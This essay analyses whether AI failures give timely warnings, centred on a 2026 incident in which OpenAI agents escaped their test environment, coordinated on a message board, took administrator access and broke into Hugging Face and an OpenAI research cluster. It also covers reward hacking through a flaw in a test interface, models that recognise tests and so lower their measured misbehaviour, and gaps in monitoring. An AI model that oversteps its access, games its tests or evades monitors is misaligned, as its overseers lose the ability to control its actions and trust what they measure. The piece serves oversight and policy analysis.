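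Cotra's "more than half of the way" is a subjective estimate. It also compares the attack with hacks that companies had made public, so part of the jump may reflect earlier hacks they had not disclosed. But there does seem to have been a real change. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, contrasts the attack with an earlier episode in which a Claude model broke out of its test environment. A simulated user had told that model to escape, and it did not go on to attack anyone.

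A more hopeful reading is that people detected the attack, survived it and studied it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) says that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls the attack fortunate because outsiders would not otherwise have learned of OpenAI's internal failures.

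The claim about detection is the weakest part of this reading. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on the test, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring techniques, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of attack.

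Testers could find out whether clear warnings are running out by planting hidden misbehaviour and measuring the share that monitors miss. If that share rises with each generation of models, Cotra is probably right, but if it stays low, people can expect more warnings. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

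### Failures that recur in stronger models

Reward hacking has persisted as AI systems have become far more capable. About a decade ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that an agent meant to recreate a piece of software had instead exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and submitted the copy. In both cases, training rewarded a score that was not tied closely enough to what the designers wanted.

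The remedy carries over less well. Changing how the boat game awarded points could have fixed it, but no such change would have closed a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI also found that attempts to look for hidden files and probe network settings became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, and that training then reinforced them.

Persistence is another behavior that recurs. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic had independently described its own models' habit of working around obstacles instead of stopping. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta has also admitted that its AI went rogue. Similar incidents at several companies need not have the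 same cause in the models, though, as ITPro also reports that misconfigurations at a single testing firm led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's best evidence for a remedy comes from a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get. Even that may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If one agent in 1,000 would break in and the company launches 20,000, it should expect 20 break-ins. A hundredfold reduction lowers the expected number to 0.2, which still leaves an 18% chance of at least one. One agent's actions can also draw in others, as in July, when hundreds of agents joined a message board that a single agent had set up.

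Developers also have to measure whether a remedy still works on the next model, and models that recognise tests make this harder. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* in those and at rate *b* in the rest. The developer then measures

m = ra + (1 − r)b

With *a* at 1% and *b* at 20%, the result depends heavily on *r*:

| Tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the developer measures |
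|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 1.2% |

If three successive models had these scores, the developer would seem to have cut misbehaviour almost ninefold. But all three would misbehave 20% of the time in real use, as long as they did not mistake it for a test.

The figures are invented, but the problem also occurs in real tests. For example, in the exercise Anthropic built after its hacking incidents, whenever the newer Claude models did harm, they had first said their surroundings were simulated. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' awareness of tests as one of three reasons why outsiders learn too little from examining a finished model. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply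 taught the model to game them.

A model's beliefs about testing can make it behave better or worse, so a developer cannot correct a test score by a fixed factor. OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested, but many misunderstood the scoring and so kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answers they needed. Mythos 5 did harm while treating real systems as part of a simulation.

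A developer could test whether mechanisms persist by applying a remedy to one model, publishing the failure rate it expects in the next, and then measuring that rate in real use as well as in tests. Several correct predictions in a row, across large increases in ability, would favour Christiano and Marks, while repeated wrong predictions would favour Yudkowsky, especially if the test scores had looked good each time. Even a long run of correct predictions would not rule out that the pattern breaks when an AI first becomes able to take over, which was Byrnes's objection to relying on small steps.

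### The speed of study

METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident like July's could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. METR has taken about as long or somewhat longer to review Anthropic's risk reports. It published a review of the February report in May, and reviews of two parts of the August report in October and November.

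An inquiry takes a few months at most, but W, the wait for an explanation, can be longer. July's inquiries only partly explained how the behaviour originated in training, and Google's accidental confirmation of the effect of penalising reasoning came about 19 months after OpenAI described it. If 4 new mechanisms appeared each year and each took 19 months to explain, about 6 would be unexplained at any one time.

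Meanwhile, AI companies are moving faster. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Claude could speed up the code for training a small model 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. The post, dated 30 September, also reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for a slower pace.

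None of these figures measures λ. Faster development might produce new kinds of failure at the same rate as before, or it might mostly produce old ones. If doubling the pace of development also doubled the number of new mechanisms, to 8 a year, a six-month wait for an explanation would leave 4 unexplained at any one time instead of 2. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of change, which suggests that research was already falling behind in some respects.

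Companies could shorten the wait by publishing more. Cotra says researchers at one company learn about another's safety work mainly from public papers and reports, which rarely give enough detail for them to copy a method and test it on their own models. Law and competition make it hard to share the details privately.

AI could further shorten the time it takes to explain a failure mechanism. If a six-month study is 70% analysis, which an AI can do ten times as fast, and 30% checking by people, it would take 2.2 months with AI. With 4 new mechanisms a year, fewer than one would be unexplained at a time, on average. Even instant analysis would leave 1.8 months of checking, so people would be tempted to check less.

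The same AIs could also speed up the development of new models. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, estimates a chance of about 50% that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If automation raised the number of new mechanisms tenfold, to 40 a year, more than 7 would be unexplained at any given time, even with the faster studies. Kokotajlo compares people in that situation to a board whose company is staffed entirely by AIs and which has to rely on AI-generated explanations of what is happening.

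Those explanations could be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's AI analyst sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. If the analyst and the agents share a fault, the analyst may treat that fault as normal. Rein recommends treating everything a possibly hostile AI writes as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record it as carefully as any other critical security system. Researchers could also test an AI investigator on models with planted faults, checking whether it finds the right cause and correctly predicts the effect of removing it.

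If developers kept a public list of failure mechanisms, with the date each first appeared and the date someone characterised it, anyone could calculate λ and W instead of assuming them. METR has already asked companies to track incidents systematically. Someone would still have to decide which incidents share a mechanism, and that decision could change λ a great deal.

### From warning to action

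OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. The table combines the company's account with The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service that supplied their software | A monitor raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
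| 4–5 July | Overloaded that service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed |
| 8–12 July | Set up a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Monitors of written reasoning were not running on the test |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an inquiry, which uncovered the attack |

This supports Christiano's expectation that smaller failures come first, but it is poor evidence that people will learn from them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Something similar happened between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, when the people who understood the danger did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

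Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or in a test. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and building tasks that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the test in June if someone had rated the alert as severe.

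These changes were expensive, and OpenAI made the first of them within weeks, but it did so after a public attack on another company, not after the warnings in May and June. The changes may also be too narrow. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

American legislators mostly responded with proposals. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six members of the House introduced a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to a report reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office. A separate Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models. In September, two more members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would require the government's standards institute to publish guidelines on securing agents, according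 to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California. The group did not seek money but asked for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

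Like Barkett and colleagues, the writers Arnold and Llerena want an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, according to Common Dreams. Their version would be a federal body that could demand documents and testimony. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Such an agency would help even if Congress passed none of the other bills, because it could find out whether companies follow their own rules.

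The best evidence that developers act on warnings would be runs they stopped because of an ambiguous alert, before anyone outside the company was harmed and before the press knew. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes this fairly easy to check. An auditor could compare the time of each severe alert with the time the run stopped, then look at a sample of the alerts that staff rated as minor.
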